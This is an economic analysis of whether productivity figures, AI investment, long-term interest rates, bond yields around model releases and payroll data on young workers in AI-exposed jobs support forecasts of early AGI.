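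Executives may also miss real gains. If AI saves each employee ten minutes a day, a manager might not notice, or the employee might take a longer break. The survey is therefore better evidence against large effects than against small ones. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year. That would be enough to matter in the official figures, but far less than Amodei's growth forecasts would require.

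Productivity gains from AI should be easiest to find in programming, since AI is unusually good at it and programmers adopted AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

On the highest figure, programmers did 2.8 times as much coding to produce 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took more than twice as much coding as before. Some of the extra coding may be waste, because AI can write long programs where short ones would do, and some may have made each release better. The rest of the gap probably reflects work that AI did not speed up as much, such as deciding what to build, checking that the code is safe and making sure it works with everything else.

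Whether more releases lead to more downloads matters even more for the economy. A developer who publishes three apps instead of two has not produced 50% more value if the same number of people download them. Customers have limited time and money, and a new app may take users from an old one. GDP mostly measures what people pay for, so free software that nobody uses adds nothing to it.

The effect on national output would be small even if each new release were as valuable as the old ones. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so 30% more of it would raise output by 0.6%. Spread over three years, that would add 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. If downloads are a better guide to value than releases, the gain so far could be close to zero.

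More capable AI could remove several of these bottlenecks. Until it does, AI can do weeks' worth of programming in an afternoon with almost no visible effect on the productivity figures. A forecaster who extrapolates from coding activity alone will expect economic effects that are much too large or much too early.

### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon bet

Before ChatGPT existed, Brynjolfsson publicly bet Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, that US productivity growth would average more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Gordon is known for arguing that computers have changed the economy less than electricity, running water and the car did.

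Brynjolfsson is well ahead, because growth has averaged 2.2% a year for the first six and three-quarter years of the decade. Growth would have to slow to about 1% a year from now until the end of 2029 for the decade's average to fall to 1.8%. If it returned to the 1.5% of 2007–2019, Brynjolfsson would win with an average of about 2.0%.

The bet was a good test of Gordon's pessimism but is a poor test of AGI forecasts. The 1.8% threshold is below average productivity growth since 1947, so the US can pass it without any unusual technology. Much of Brynjolfsson's lead also dates from before businesses used AI widely, and he could win even if AI stopped improving now.

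Suppose someone gives Gordon's opponent a 98% chance of winning if AGI arrives by the end of 2029, and a 93% chance if it doesn't. If that person began with even odds on AGI, a win for the opponent would raise their probability of AGI only from 50% to 51%. A win for Gordon would be stronger evidence, because they gave it a 2% chance with AGI and a 7% chance without it. Their probability of AGI would fall to about 22%, unless a recession or some other shock had plainly caused the slowdown.

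Growth over the remaining years is more informative than the result of the bet. If AI began to replace office workers on a large scale and productivity grew by 4% a year from now on, the average for the decade would be about 2.8%. If productivity grew by 1.5% a year instead, the average would be about 2.0%. Brynjolfsson would win in both cases, but only the first would be a departure from the past 80 years.

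## Is the investment boom evidence for early AGI?

US productivity has grown at roughly its long-run average rate since 2019, but spending on AI data centers has almost doubled in a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. In April 2026, they planned to spend up to $725 billion that year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. By the end of October, their planned spending had risen to about $750 billion, including roughly $220 billion by Amazon, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026).

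| Year | Capital spending by the four companies | Equivalent share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $410 billion | 1.3% |
| 2026, as planned in April | Up to $725 billion | 2.2% |
| 2026, as planned in October | About $750 billion | 2.3% |

The percentages show only the rough scale of the spending, because some of the money is spent in other countries or on things like Amazon's warehouses. Higher prices also explain part of the increase. Meta raised its budget in April partly because components had become more expensive.

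### How data centers enter GDP

GDP counts new buildings and equipment as investment in the year a company buys them. Because the investment figure includes goods made abroad, statisticians then subtract imports. The subtraction removes foreign production that was already counted, so it doesn't mean that imports shrink the economy.

A company that spends $100 billion on data centers might pay $60 billion for imported chips and servers and $40 billion to American builders, electricians and makers of cooling equipment. Investment would then rise by $100 billion, imports by $60 billion, and GDP by $40 billion. GDP would rise by the full $40 billion only if the workers would otherwise have been idle. If the electricians left housing projects to take these jobs, home building would fall and GDP would rise by less.

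Software that a company writes for itself has no sale price, so BEA values it at what it cost to write, mainly programmers' pay. If $1 billion of work produces an AI model that earns $10 billion, only the $1 billion counts as investment. Much of the work businesses do to reorganize around AI doesn't count as investment.

The boost to growth depends on how much spending rises from one year to the next. An increase from $410 billion to $750 billion equals 1.1% of US GDP. If imports make up 60% of that increase, as in the example, the boom adds about 0.4 percentage points to growth in 2026. If the companies spent another $750 billion in 2027, that spending would add almost nothing to that year's growth.

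Building data centers raises GDP whether or not the AI works. A data center that nobody ever switched on would add the same $40 billion to GDP in the year it was built. It would barely change output per hour at first, because the builders' hours count too. Once finished, it would add to measured capital, and if it then produced nothing, TFP would fall. TFP is therefore a better guide than GDP to whether the investment has paid off.

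### What companies must expect to spend this much

Companies investing $750 billion a year in AI could earn an adequate return with much less than AGI. If the equipment lasts five years and they want a 10% annual return, each year's investment must earn about $200 billion a year after running costs. After five years of spending at this rate, they would need about $1 trillion a year, a little under 1% of world output. AI could plausibly earn that as a tool for programmers, advertisers and office workers without being able to replace most of them.

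Some of the spending may also be defensive. Google has added AI to its search engine to keep up with chatbots, even though it earns less from AI searches. If falling behind would cost Google $60 billion a year in profit, it makes sense to spend $50 billion a year to prevent that, even if AI never raises its total profit.

Shareholders seem less confident than executives. On October 29, after Alphabet reported slower advertising growth and kept its spending plans, its shares fell by a record amount, losing nearly $500 billion in value. But demand for computing power is real. Google's cloud sales had more than doubled in a year, and Microsoft's had grown 48%.

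Strong demand doesn't rule out a bubble. Internet companies were greatly overpriced in the late 1990s, even though the internet went on to become central to the economy. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) concludes that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry, such as highly valued start-ups and speculative data centers. It also cites a Goldman Sachs model in which AI investment rises from about $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. That is growth of about 16% a year, compared with more than 80% for the four companies in 2026, so even this forecast of continued growth implies a sharp slowdown.

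*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) describes a model by Wachter and Wachter (2026) that gives a more bullish reading of the investment boom. The model combines technology companies' spending with industry forecasts, which together imply expectations of high GDP growth, though with great uncertainty. The result is only as reliable as those forecasts, which come from people with a stake in the boom.

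High investment is weak evidence for early AGI. For example, someone might think that spending on this scale was 90% likely if AGI was coming by 2030, and 60% likely if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would raise a 20% probability of AGI by 2030 to 27%. A collapse in spending would be more informative, because most insider forecasts rely on large increases in computing power.

### Interest rates as a forecast of growth

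Executives at a few companies decide how many data centers to build, but long-term interest rates depend on a much larger group, including pension funds, foreign governments and anyone else who might buy US government bonds. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that these rates show whether investors expect AI to transform the economy.

Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and someone who expects humanity to be extinct has none. If many people held either belief, they would lend less and borrow more, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) would rise. Hopes and fears about AI should therefore both raise it, whereas share prices would rise with hopes of profit and fall with fears of catastrophe.

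The essay uses a standard formula:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth rate of consumption, which the essay takes to be economic growth. ρ measures how much people discount the future, either from impatience or because they might die. σ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to being poor now and rich later. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

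Nobody is certain of 30% growth, so the interest lenders ask for should depend on how likely they think transformative AI is. If it arrives, a bond that pays out in 30 years could be worth very little to lenders because they will be dozens of times richer by then, or nothing because they will be dead. A lender should therefore treat a 5% yearly chance of transformative AI much like a 5% yearly chance that the borrower won't repay, and ask for about 5 percentage points more interest.

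The table gives Chow and colleagues' results. They assumed that transformative AI would have an 85% chance of causing 30% annual growth and a 15% chance of causing extinction. Without transformative AI, the 30-year real interest rate in their model is 2.8%.

| Investors' belief at the end of 2022 | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points |
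| 45% chance by 2043 | 3.1 points |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The last row follows from the comparison with a risky borrower, since a 50% chance within five years is about 13% a year. The balance between growth and extinction has little effect on the rate. In the version with a 45% chance by 2043, raising the risk of extinction from zero to certainty increases the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

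The actual 30-year rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors gave transformative AI a very low chance of arriving within ten years.

The evidence for the formula is reasonable but limited. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), found that higher real rates in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The bonds used to measure these rates have existed for only a few decades, so the data contain few independent cases, and none of the countries came close to 30% growth. The best evidence on how extinction risk affects saving comes from individuals. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their life expectancy, which fits the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner.

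The formula also shows that the test applies only to forecasts of explosive growth or catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, economists expected growth of 3.3% in the rapid scenario, compared with 2.5% otherwise. Investors who were sure of the rapid scenario would add 0.8 percentage points to real rates over those five years. If they gave it a 14% chance, as the economists did, they would add about 0.1 points, too little to detect. Investors could therefore expect AGI by 2030 and still accept ordinary interest rates if they also expected businesses to adopt it slowly.

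### Real yields since 2022

The usual measure of the long-term real rate is the yield on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), government bonds whose value rises with consumer prices. The 30-year yield has risen considerably since the essay appeared.

| Date | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | −0.6% |
| End of 2022 | 1.6% |
| Mid-July 2026 | 2.9% |
| November 23, 2026 | 3.2% |

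The November figure comes from the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). The figures for 2021 and July 2026 come from Richter's *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction* (2026). Richter adds that large purchases by the Federal Reserve had pushed the yield below zero during the pandemic. The ten-year yield has risen too. The government sold ten-year TIPS on November 19 at a yield of 2.903%, the highest at any such auction since July 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026).

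In Chow and colleagues' model, a 1.6-point rise in the real interest rate since 2022 would fit investors moving from no belief in transformative AI to giving it roughly a 25% chance by 2043. But a real rate of 3.2% is only 0.4 points above the model's rate for a world without AI, which would suggest a chance of less than 10%. The two estimates differ because the model predicted too high a rate in 2022. Nobody knows the normal real rate to within a percentage point, so the test can't distinguish a 10% chance from a 25% one.

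Yields also rise for many reasons that have little to do with AGI. Towfighi (2026), in *30-year US Treasury yield hits highest level in 19 years*, blamed government deficits and inflation from the war with Iran. Inflation is the less convincing explanation for higher real yields. Mint's *Inflation isn’t causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* (2026) calculated that real yields accounted for 92% of the rise in the ordinary ten-year yield since the war began, while investors' inflation expectations had barely changed. It attributed the rise to heavy government borrowing and a greater reliance on private buyers, who demand a higher return. By November, investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise its interest rate in December.

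AI has probably contributed to higher interest rates, because technology companies now compete with the government for loans. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). This borrowing would push up rates even if the data centers turned out to be a waste of money.

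Comparing bonds of different lengths gives a rough idea of what investors expect after 2030. In late November the five-year real yield was 2.58% and the ten-year real yield was 2.78%. The ten-year yield is roughly the average of the rates for its two halves, so investors were accepting about 3% a year from late 2031 to late 2036. With the essay's values for ρ and σ, that rate corresponds to annual growth of about 2%. If investors were sure of 10% annual growth, the low end of what Amodei has called possible, the same formula would give a rate of 11%. Even a one-in-five chance of such growth should add about 1.4 percentage points to the rate.

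Few investors, therefore, can both share the most aggressive insider timelines and expect explosive growth to follow quickly. How much this counts against the timelines depends on how much investors know. They can't take account of evidence they haven't seen, such as the material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

### Bond yields around AI releases

Many things affect bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by looking at yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, whereas they should have risen if news of better AI made investors expect faster growth. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models, and lasted about six weeks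 afterward.

The study grouped the releases by how forecasts changed at the time on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. The expected date of general AI moved earlier for 17 releases and later for the other 13. Yields fell clearly only in the first group, which makes coincidence less likely.

The statistics are fragile because they rest on only 30 dates. Andrews and Farboodi compared the changes with those around random dates and corrected for the number of bonds they tested. In the 15 trading days on either side of a release, a fall this large would happen by chance about 4% of the time. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, which is not significant by the usual standards. For the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward, the figures were 0.7% and 4%. A stricter test that makes no assumption about when companies release models gave weaker results throughout.

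If the effect is real, the formula implies that each release lowered either expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the total drop would be 1.5 points in expected growth or 2.9 points in the yearly chance. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid AI progress made investors so much more pessimistic about growth or so much less worried about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi also found these numbers surprisingly large and turned to other explanations.

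One reason interest rates may not rise with AI-driven growth is that AI's gains may go to people who don't buy many bonds. Imagine an economy with a shareholder and an office worker. Good news about AI makes the shareholder richer, but the worker fears for her job and puts more of her pay into safe bonds. The extra demand raises bond prices and lowers yields, even though the economy will grow faster. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes results from a model of this kind by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero.

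Chow and colleagues had already considered inequality and thought it would matter less. They argued that rich people influence interest rates the most because they have the most money, and that they would want to spend some of their future wealth now. They also doubted that the economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting almost everyone. The disagreement is mostly about who sets the price of bonds. If the winners from AI keep their wealth in shares, worried workers could influence bond prices more than their wealth would suggest.

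Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) offers some support for the idea that the effect on yields depends on who gains from AI. He found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only the developer controls, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download and run. Open models might spread the gains more widely. All the flagship models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample were closed, so AI progress as a whole may have lowered yields less than their results suggest.

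Yields could also fall because wealthy people save more of what they gain, or because faster growth would help the government repay its debts. The second explanation fits the data poorly, since the price of insurance against a US default hardly changed around the releases.

Other models give different results. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), also by Maresca, households expect their wealth to determine how much they gain from AI, so they compete to build it up beforehand and interest rates rise. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can bring new products as well as more of the old ones. If AI companies were likely to invent an expensive treatment that added 20 healthy years to people's lives, many people would save more to afford it.

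These objections weaken the test considerably, because if news about AI can lower yields, moderate yields don't prove that investors expect ordinary growth. But the objections don't show that investors expect AGI either. The ten-year real yield was about 1.8% in November 2025, close to its level at the end of 2022, so roughly equal upward pressure must have offset any downward pressure from 30 releases.

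Chow and colleagues suggested that anyone who believes investors are wrong could bet that long-term bond prices will fall, but warned that this bet pays off only if other investors change their minds in time. Someone who made the bet with long-dated TIPS at the end of 2022 would have profited, because yields then rose by 1.6 percentage points, which cuts the price of such bonds by roughly 30%. But much of the profit would have been due to government borrowing and the Federal Reserve, so it would not show that the investor was right about AI.

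## Are fewer young people being hired into AI-exposed jobs?

In a large Stanford study of payroll records from American firms, the number of 22–25-year-olds working in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while the number in less exposed occupations rose by about 10%. The decline came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from laying more of them off. It is substantial for new graduates, but far smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs that Amodei warned could come by May 2030.

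### The payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. The paper first appeared in August 2025, and the August 2026 version covers January 2021 to June 2026. It follows a constant set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. Otherwise, the number of young programmers would seem to drop whenever a big software company switched to another payroll provider.

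Keeping only firms that lasted the whole period biases the sample toward healthier firms. Its total employment grew by 6.3% from November 2022 to June 2026, about twice as fast as all US payroll employment. It also overrepresents large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample.

They ranked occupations by exposure using GPT-4's ratings, from a 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, of how far language models could take over or speed up each task in a job. They then divided the occupations into fifths. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the main results every month on a public dashboard. It counts each occupation equally when forming the groups, so they contain very different numbers of workers.

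| Group of occupations | Examples | Share of workers in the dashboard's sample, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Least exposed fifth | Cleaners, plumbers, home health aides | 6.4% |
| Second fifth | Electricians, waiters, security guards | 13.7% |
| Third fifth | Nurses, schoolteachers, truck drivers | 13.9% |
| Fourth fifth | Lawyers, financial analysts, hotel desk clerks | 27.7% |
| Most exposed fifth | Software developers, accountants, customer service representatives | 38.3% |

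GPT-4 is an old model, so its ratings may miss jobs that today's AI agents could do. But the choice of ratings doesn't seem to matter much. Employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by 10–13% when exposure was measured in five other ways.

### The 19% gap

The main result, which might be called the kept-pace gap, is how far employment of young workers in exposed occupations falls short of what it would be if it had grown at the same rate as employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. Exposed occupations are the top two fifths by exposure, and less exposed occupations are the other three fifths.

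Suppose there were 100 young workers in exposed jobs in November 2022. After an 11% fall, there are 89. If their number had grown by 10%, as it did in the less exposed jobs, there would be 110. The gap is the shortfall as a share of that 110:

1 − 89/110 = 19%

Almost half of the 21-worker shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, which may be partly a result of the fall in the exposed ones. For example, a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes an electrician's apprentice widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the exposed jobs and raising it in the less exposed ones.

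Total employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample fell by only about 2% between November 2022 and June 2026, although every older group grew. The gap is therefore not the share of young people who have lost their jobs. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, 57 were in exposed occupations and 43 in less exposed ones. By June 2026, there were about 51 in exposed occupations and 47 in less exposed ones for every 100 workers at the start.

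People aged 22 to 25 hold about 7% of the jobs in the sample, so a loss of six jobs per 100 young workers is less than 0.5% of all jobs in it. This is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of economy-wide displacement. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, slightly less than the average of 6%. A change this small would barely show in the national unemployment rate.

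The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%. If companies had simply needed less accounting or software, experienced accountants and programmers should have suffered too.

### Why earlier versions reported 13% and 16%

The first version of the study reported a 13% relative decline, using data up to July 2025, and a later version reported 16%, using data up to September 2025. Both figures came from a regression that compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month.

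A bank might employ many young analysts and few cleaners. If high interest rates make it freeze all hiring, the number of young people in AI-exposed jobs falls even though AI didn't cause the freeze. The regression removes this effect by comparing the analysts only with the bank's own cleaners.

Brynjolfsson and his coauthors now emphasize a simpler measure of the gap because it "requires no modeling choices". By that measure, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% 11 months later, an increase of 4 percentage points. The older 13% figure used a different measure, so comparing it with the new 19% would wrongly suggest an increase of 6 points.

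The within-firm results have become weaker. The researchers improved how they match job titles to exposure ratings and added almost a year of data. When they repeated the original test, they found a fall of about 5% for the most exposed fifth of jobs relative to the least exposed fifth. This is less than half the original estimate, and chance could easily produce it. The second most exposed fifth fell by about 12%, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Under looser rules that included smaller firms, the falls were about 7% and 11%, both statistically significant. If AI is the cause, it is odd that the most exposed jobs fell less than the next group.

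Missing job titles add some uncertainty to the simpler figures too. About 30% of the records lack a title, and the researchers fill many of these gaps from the same worker's earlier or later records. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth is down 12% since November 2022 with the gaps filled, and 8% without. The pattern holds either way, but a third of the 12% fall depends on filling the gaps.

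### Hiring, automation and pay

A company's group of workers aged 22 to 25 can shrink without any layoffs because people leave the group when they turn 26. Suppose a company has 100 analysts in that age range, and 30% of them quit or turn 26 each year. The company has to hire 30 a year to keep the group the same size. If it hires only 27, the group shrinks by three in the first year and eventually settles at 90.

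The ADP records are consistent with this. Since 2022, workers of all ages have been less likely to leave their firms. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, which is the opposite of what layoffs would cause. Instead, a gap opened in hiring rates. A firm with fewer departures has fewer places to fill, so the drop in departures may explain part of the fall in hiring.

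The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, rather than to help them do the tasks themselves. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors took this distinction from Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude. Asking Claude to format a document counts as automation, but asking it to explain a concept or check a draft does not. Occupations with a lot of automation include accountants and receptionists.

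One regression included automation, helpful use and total use of Claude. Employment growth for young workers was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation above average on automation (higher than about five in six occupations, if the scores follow a bell curve). The difference was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. Helpful use had no clear relationship with employment growth for young workers but was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40.

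This age pattern is the study's best evidence about how AI might be affecting employment. The researchers suggest that AI is good at what people can learn from books, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn from years of practice. The decline was steepest in the states that use Claude most, where employment of young people in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19%. Those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies.

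The researchers found no obvious link between AI exposure and inflation-adjusted pay among young new hires, though one might expect starting salaries to fall if companies wanted fewer junior analysts. Pay for people of all ages who stayed in their jobs grew slightly more slowly in exposed occupations. The data cover only base salary, so they would not show a cut in bonuses or stock grants. Employers also dislike cutting salaries and may prefer to hire fewer people at the usual rate.

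### Education, earlier trends and national surveys

High interest rates, remote work and a slump in technology hiring could all have hurt young office workers after 2022, and the researchers tested each explanation. Leaving out computer occupations barely changed the decline, and leaving out technology firms reduced it only slightly. The table shows the results after they adjusted for differences between occupations, using firms with records back to 2018.

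| Adjustment | Employment growth of 22–25-year-olds, most exposed fifth minus least exposed, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points (not statistically significant) |

Only the adjustment for education makes a large difference, and it is hard to interpret. In every occupation in the least exposed fifth, at most 35% of workers are college graduates, so comparing more and less exposed jobs largely means comparing graduate and non-graduate work. If something other than AI, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, has made recent graduates less attractive to employers, the 9-point figure is the better estimate. But if AI replaces graduates because it can do what degrees teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect, and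 the 18-point figure is better. The researchers treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

They also found that exposed and less exposed jobs were diverging before ChatGPT appeared. Early in the pandemic, office workers kept their jobs while cleaners and waiters lost theirs, so the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020. They had lost that lead by November 2022 and then lost another 17 points. The decline was roughly 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release, so the release did not speed it up.

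The researchers reply that a return to normal should have stopped once the gap was back at its pre-pandemic level, but the decline continued for more than three years. That is a good argument that something new has been happening since 2022, although it doesn't identify AI as the cause. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a February 2026 update found that, with the fullest set of adjustments, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably caused the earlier losses.

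National surveys show a much smaller gap. The monthly household survey is little help because it reaches only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in a typical month. The American Community Survey, a much larger annual survey by the Census Bureau, shows that employment of young workers grew 2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of jobs than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, a difference within the margin of error. The gap in the ADP sample was 13 points over the same period.

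Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration. In the national survey, young people's employment in those sectors grew 25 points faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, while in the ADP sample it grew 7 points more slowly. In professional services, information and finance, the two sources almost agree, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey in 2024, and counting respondents without weights raises the overall gap from 2 points to almost 5.

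The ADP result is therefore reasonably good evidence about banks, consultancies and software companies, but poor evidence about the whole economy. Some of the missing young workers may also have found jobs at start-ups, which the ADP sample leaves out. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the findings, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI has caused and how well the pattern applies to other firms. Several other economists think it mostly has other causes.

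### Junior jobs at firms that adopt AI

ADP removes firms' names from its records, so the payroll study can't compare companies that use AI with those that don't. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) makes that comparison using résumés and job advertisements. The May 2026 version covers 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. It classifies a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work.

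Their main test compares how junior employment changes relative to senior employment at adopting firms and at other firms. For example, if junior employment fell by 4% and senior employment rose by 5% at adopting firms, juniors there would do 9 points worse than seniors. If junior employment grew by 2% and senior employment by 1% at other firms, juniors there would do 1 point better. The difference would be 10 points. A general slump at adopting firms can't explain that difference, because it would hit senior staff too, and neither can a shortage of junior jobs at all firms.

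The actual result in the 2025 version was also about 10%. Junior employment at adopting firms began to fall behind in the first quarter of 2023, and the shortfall reached that size after six quarters. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarizes the newer results, in which senior employment barely changed and the junior decline was concentrated in the most exposed occupations. Adopting firms also increasingly dropped tasks that AI can do from junior job advertisements.

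That last finding is useful because it concerns the tasks in a job. High interest rates might lead a firm to advertise fewer junior jobs, but they would not obviously lead it to remove the tasks AI does best from the jobs it still advertises.

The method's weak point is that firms choose whether to adopt AI. A company already planning to run with fewer junior staff might hire an AI integrator for that reason. The measured difference in junior hiring also starts suspiciously early, at the beginning of 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few weeks old. Many companies that advertise for AI specialists are probably technology firms that overhired during the pandemic. The method also misses firms that adopted AI without advertising for a specialist. If those firms cut junior hiring too, the measured difference would be too small.

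The two studies both found that junior employment fell in exposed occupations while experienced workers were largely unaffected. Their agreement lends the finding some support because they have different weaknesses.

### How far the decline is from half

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell 11% in 43 months, an average of about 3% a year. If it kept falling at the same percentage rate, by May 2030 it would be about 22% below its November 2022 level and about 15% below its level in May 2025, when Amodei made his forecast. For it to halve by May 2030, even if measured from November 2022, it would have to fall by about 14% a year from now on.

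One could also measure the loss against what employment would have been without AI. Measured by the kept-pace gap, the shortfall is 19% today and would reach about 36% in May 2030 if the two groups of occupations kept diverging at the same rate. That is much closer to half, but it attributes the whole divergence to AI, including any part that comes from education or the end of the pandemic boom.

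Neither calculation measures exactly what Amodei was talking about. The exposed groups include hotel desk clerks and shipping clerks, whom few people would call white-collar, and leave out schoolteachers. Many entry-level workers are over 25, and some 25-year-olds are no longer junior. The ADP firms are also unusual, and a fall there could be larger than the national one, as it was between 2022 and 2024. Even if half of the exposed jobs held by 22–25-year-olds disappeared, the sample would lose only about 2% of its jobs, far too few to raise unemployment to 10–20%.

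The biggest omission is the possibility that the fall speeds up, as Amodei's forecast would require. The table compares a steady fall with one whose rate starts at 3% a year and doubles every year.

| June of | Fall since November 2022, steady pace | Fall since November 2022, pace doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 11% | 11% |
| 2027 | 14% | 14% |
| 2028 | 17% | 19% |
| 2029 | 19% | 29% |
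| 2030 | 22% | 46% |

In the second case, employment almost halves by mid-2030, but in mid-2028 the two paths would be only 2 points apart. Filling in missing job titles makes a bigger difference than that today.

There is little sign of such an acceleration yet. The kept-pace gap grew by almost 0.5 points a month up to July 2025 and by just under 0.4 points a month in the following year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's figures from July 2026 are slightly more worrying. In the most exposed fifth, employment of women aged 22 to 25 fell by 5.4% over the past year, compared with an average of 4.5% a year since November 2022. For men the figures were 3.1% and 2.5%. But the past year has been bad for young workers generally. In the least exposed fifth, employment of young women went from growing by 1.3% a year to shrinking by 3.6%, and growth for young men slowed from 2.7% to 1.1%.

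The existing trend may also be a poor guide because the people in the group change so quickly. Almost everyone who will be 22 to 25 in May 2030 was between 18 and 21 in June 2026, and most of those who will want office jobs haven't applied for one yet. The decline would level off if companies kept hiring at today's reduced rate, but if they halved their hiring of young people for exposed jobs from 2027 onward, the group could shrink by nearly half by 2030 without any layoffs.

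## Is AI the cause of the weak market for junior workers?

AI has probably reduced the hiring of junior workers in some occupations, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the decline. Other changes hurt young office workers' job prospects at about the same time. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, technology companies ended their pandemic hiring spree, and many employers made remote work permanent. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a study that only compares the years before and after its release could attribute the effects of any of these changes to AI.

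Recent graduates have found it harder to get work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, according to the New York Fed (2026). The rate for all US workers was 4.2% in June 2026. Most of the graduates' increase is recent. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), puts the rise over the previous three years at 1.6 percentage points. Unemployment among workers of all ages rose by roughly 0.8 points after 2022, so perhaps half of the graduates' increase reflects a weaker job market for everyone.

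### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely workers in each broad occupation group were to be claiming benefits. Programmers and office staff are normally much less likely to claim than construction workers, but this gap began to shrink in early 2022 and has disappeared in some quarters since 2023. Claims in the occupations most exposed to AI rose before ChatGPT's release and then leveled off. If AI was the cause and more firms were adopting it, claims should have kept rising.

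These records are weak evidence about new graduates, because people who have never held a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance. Early 2022 was also an unusually good time for workers, so claims were likely to rise as the boom ended. They have since returned to roughly their pre-pandemic level.

To study graduates directly, Frank and colleagues examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to start in the tenth of jobs most exposed to AI. This shortfall appeared before ChatGPT's release and changed little afterward. The same graduates were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, which suggests that the graduate market was broadly weak.

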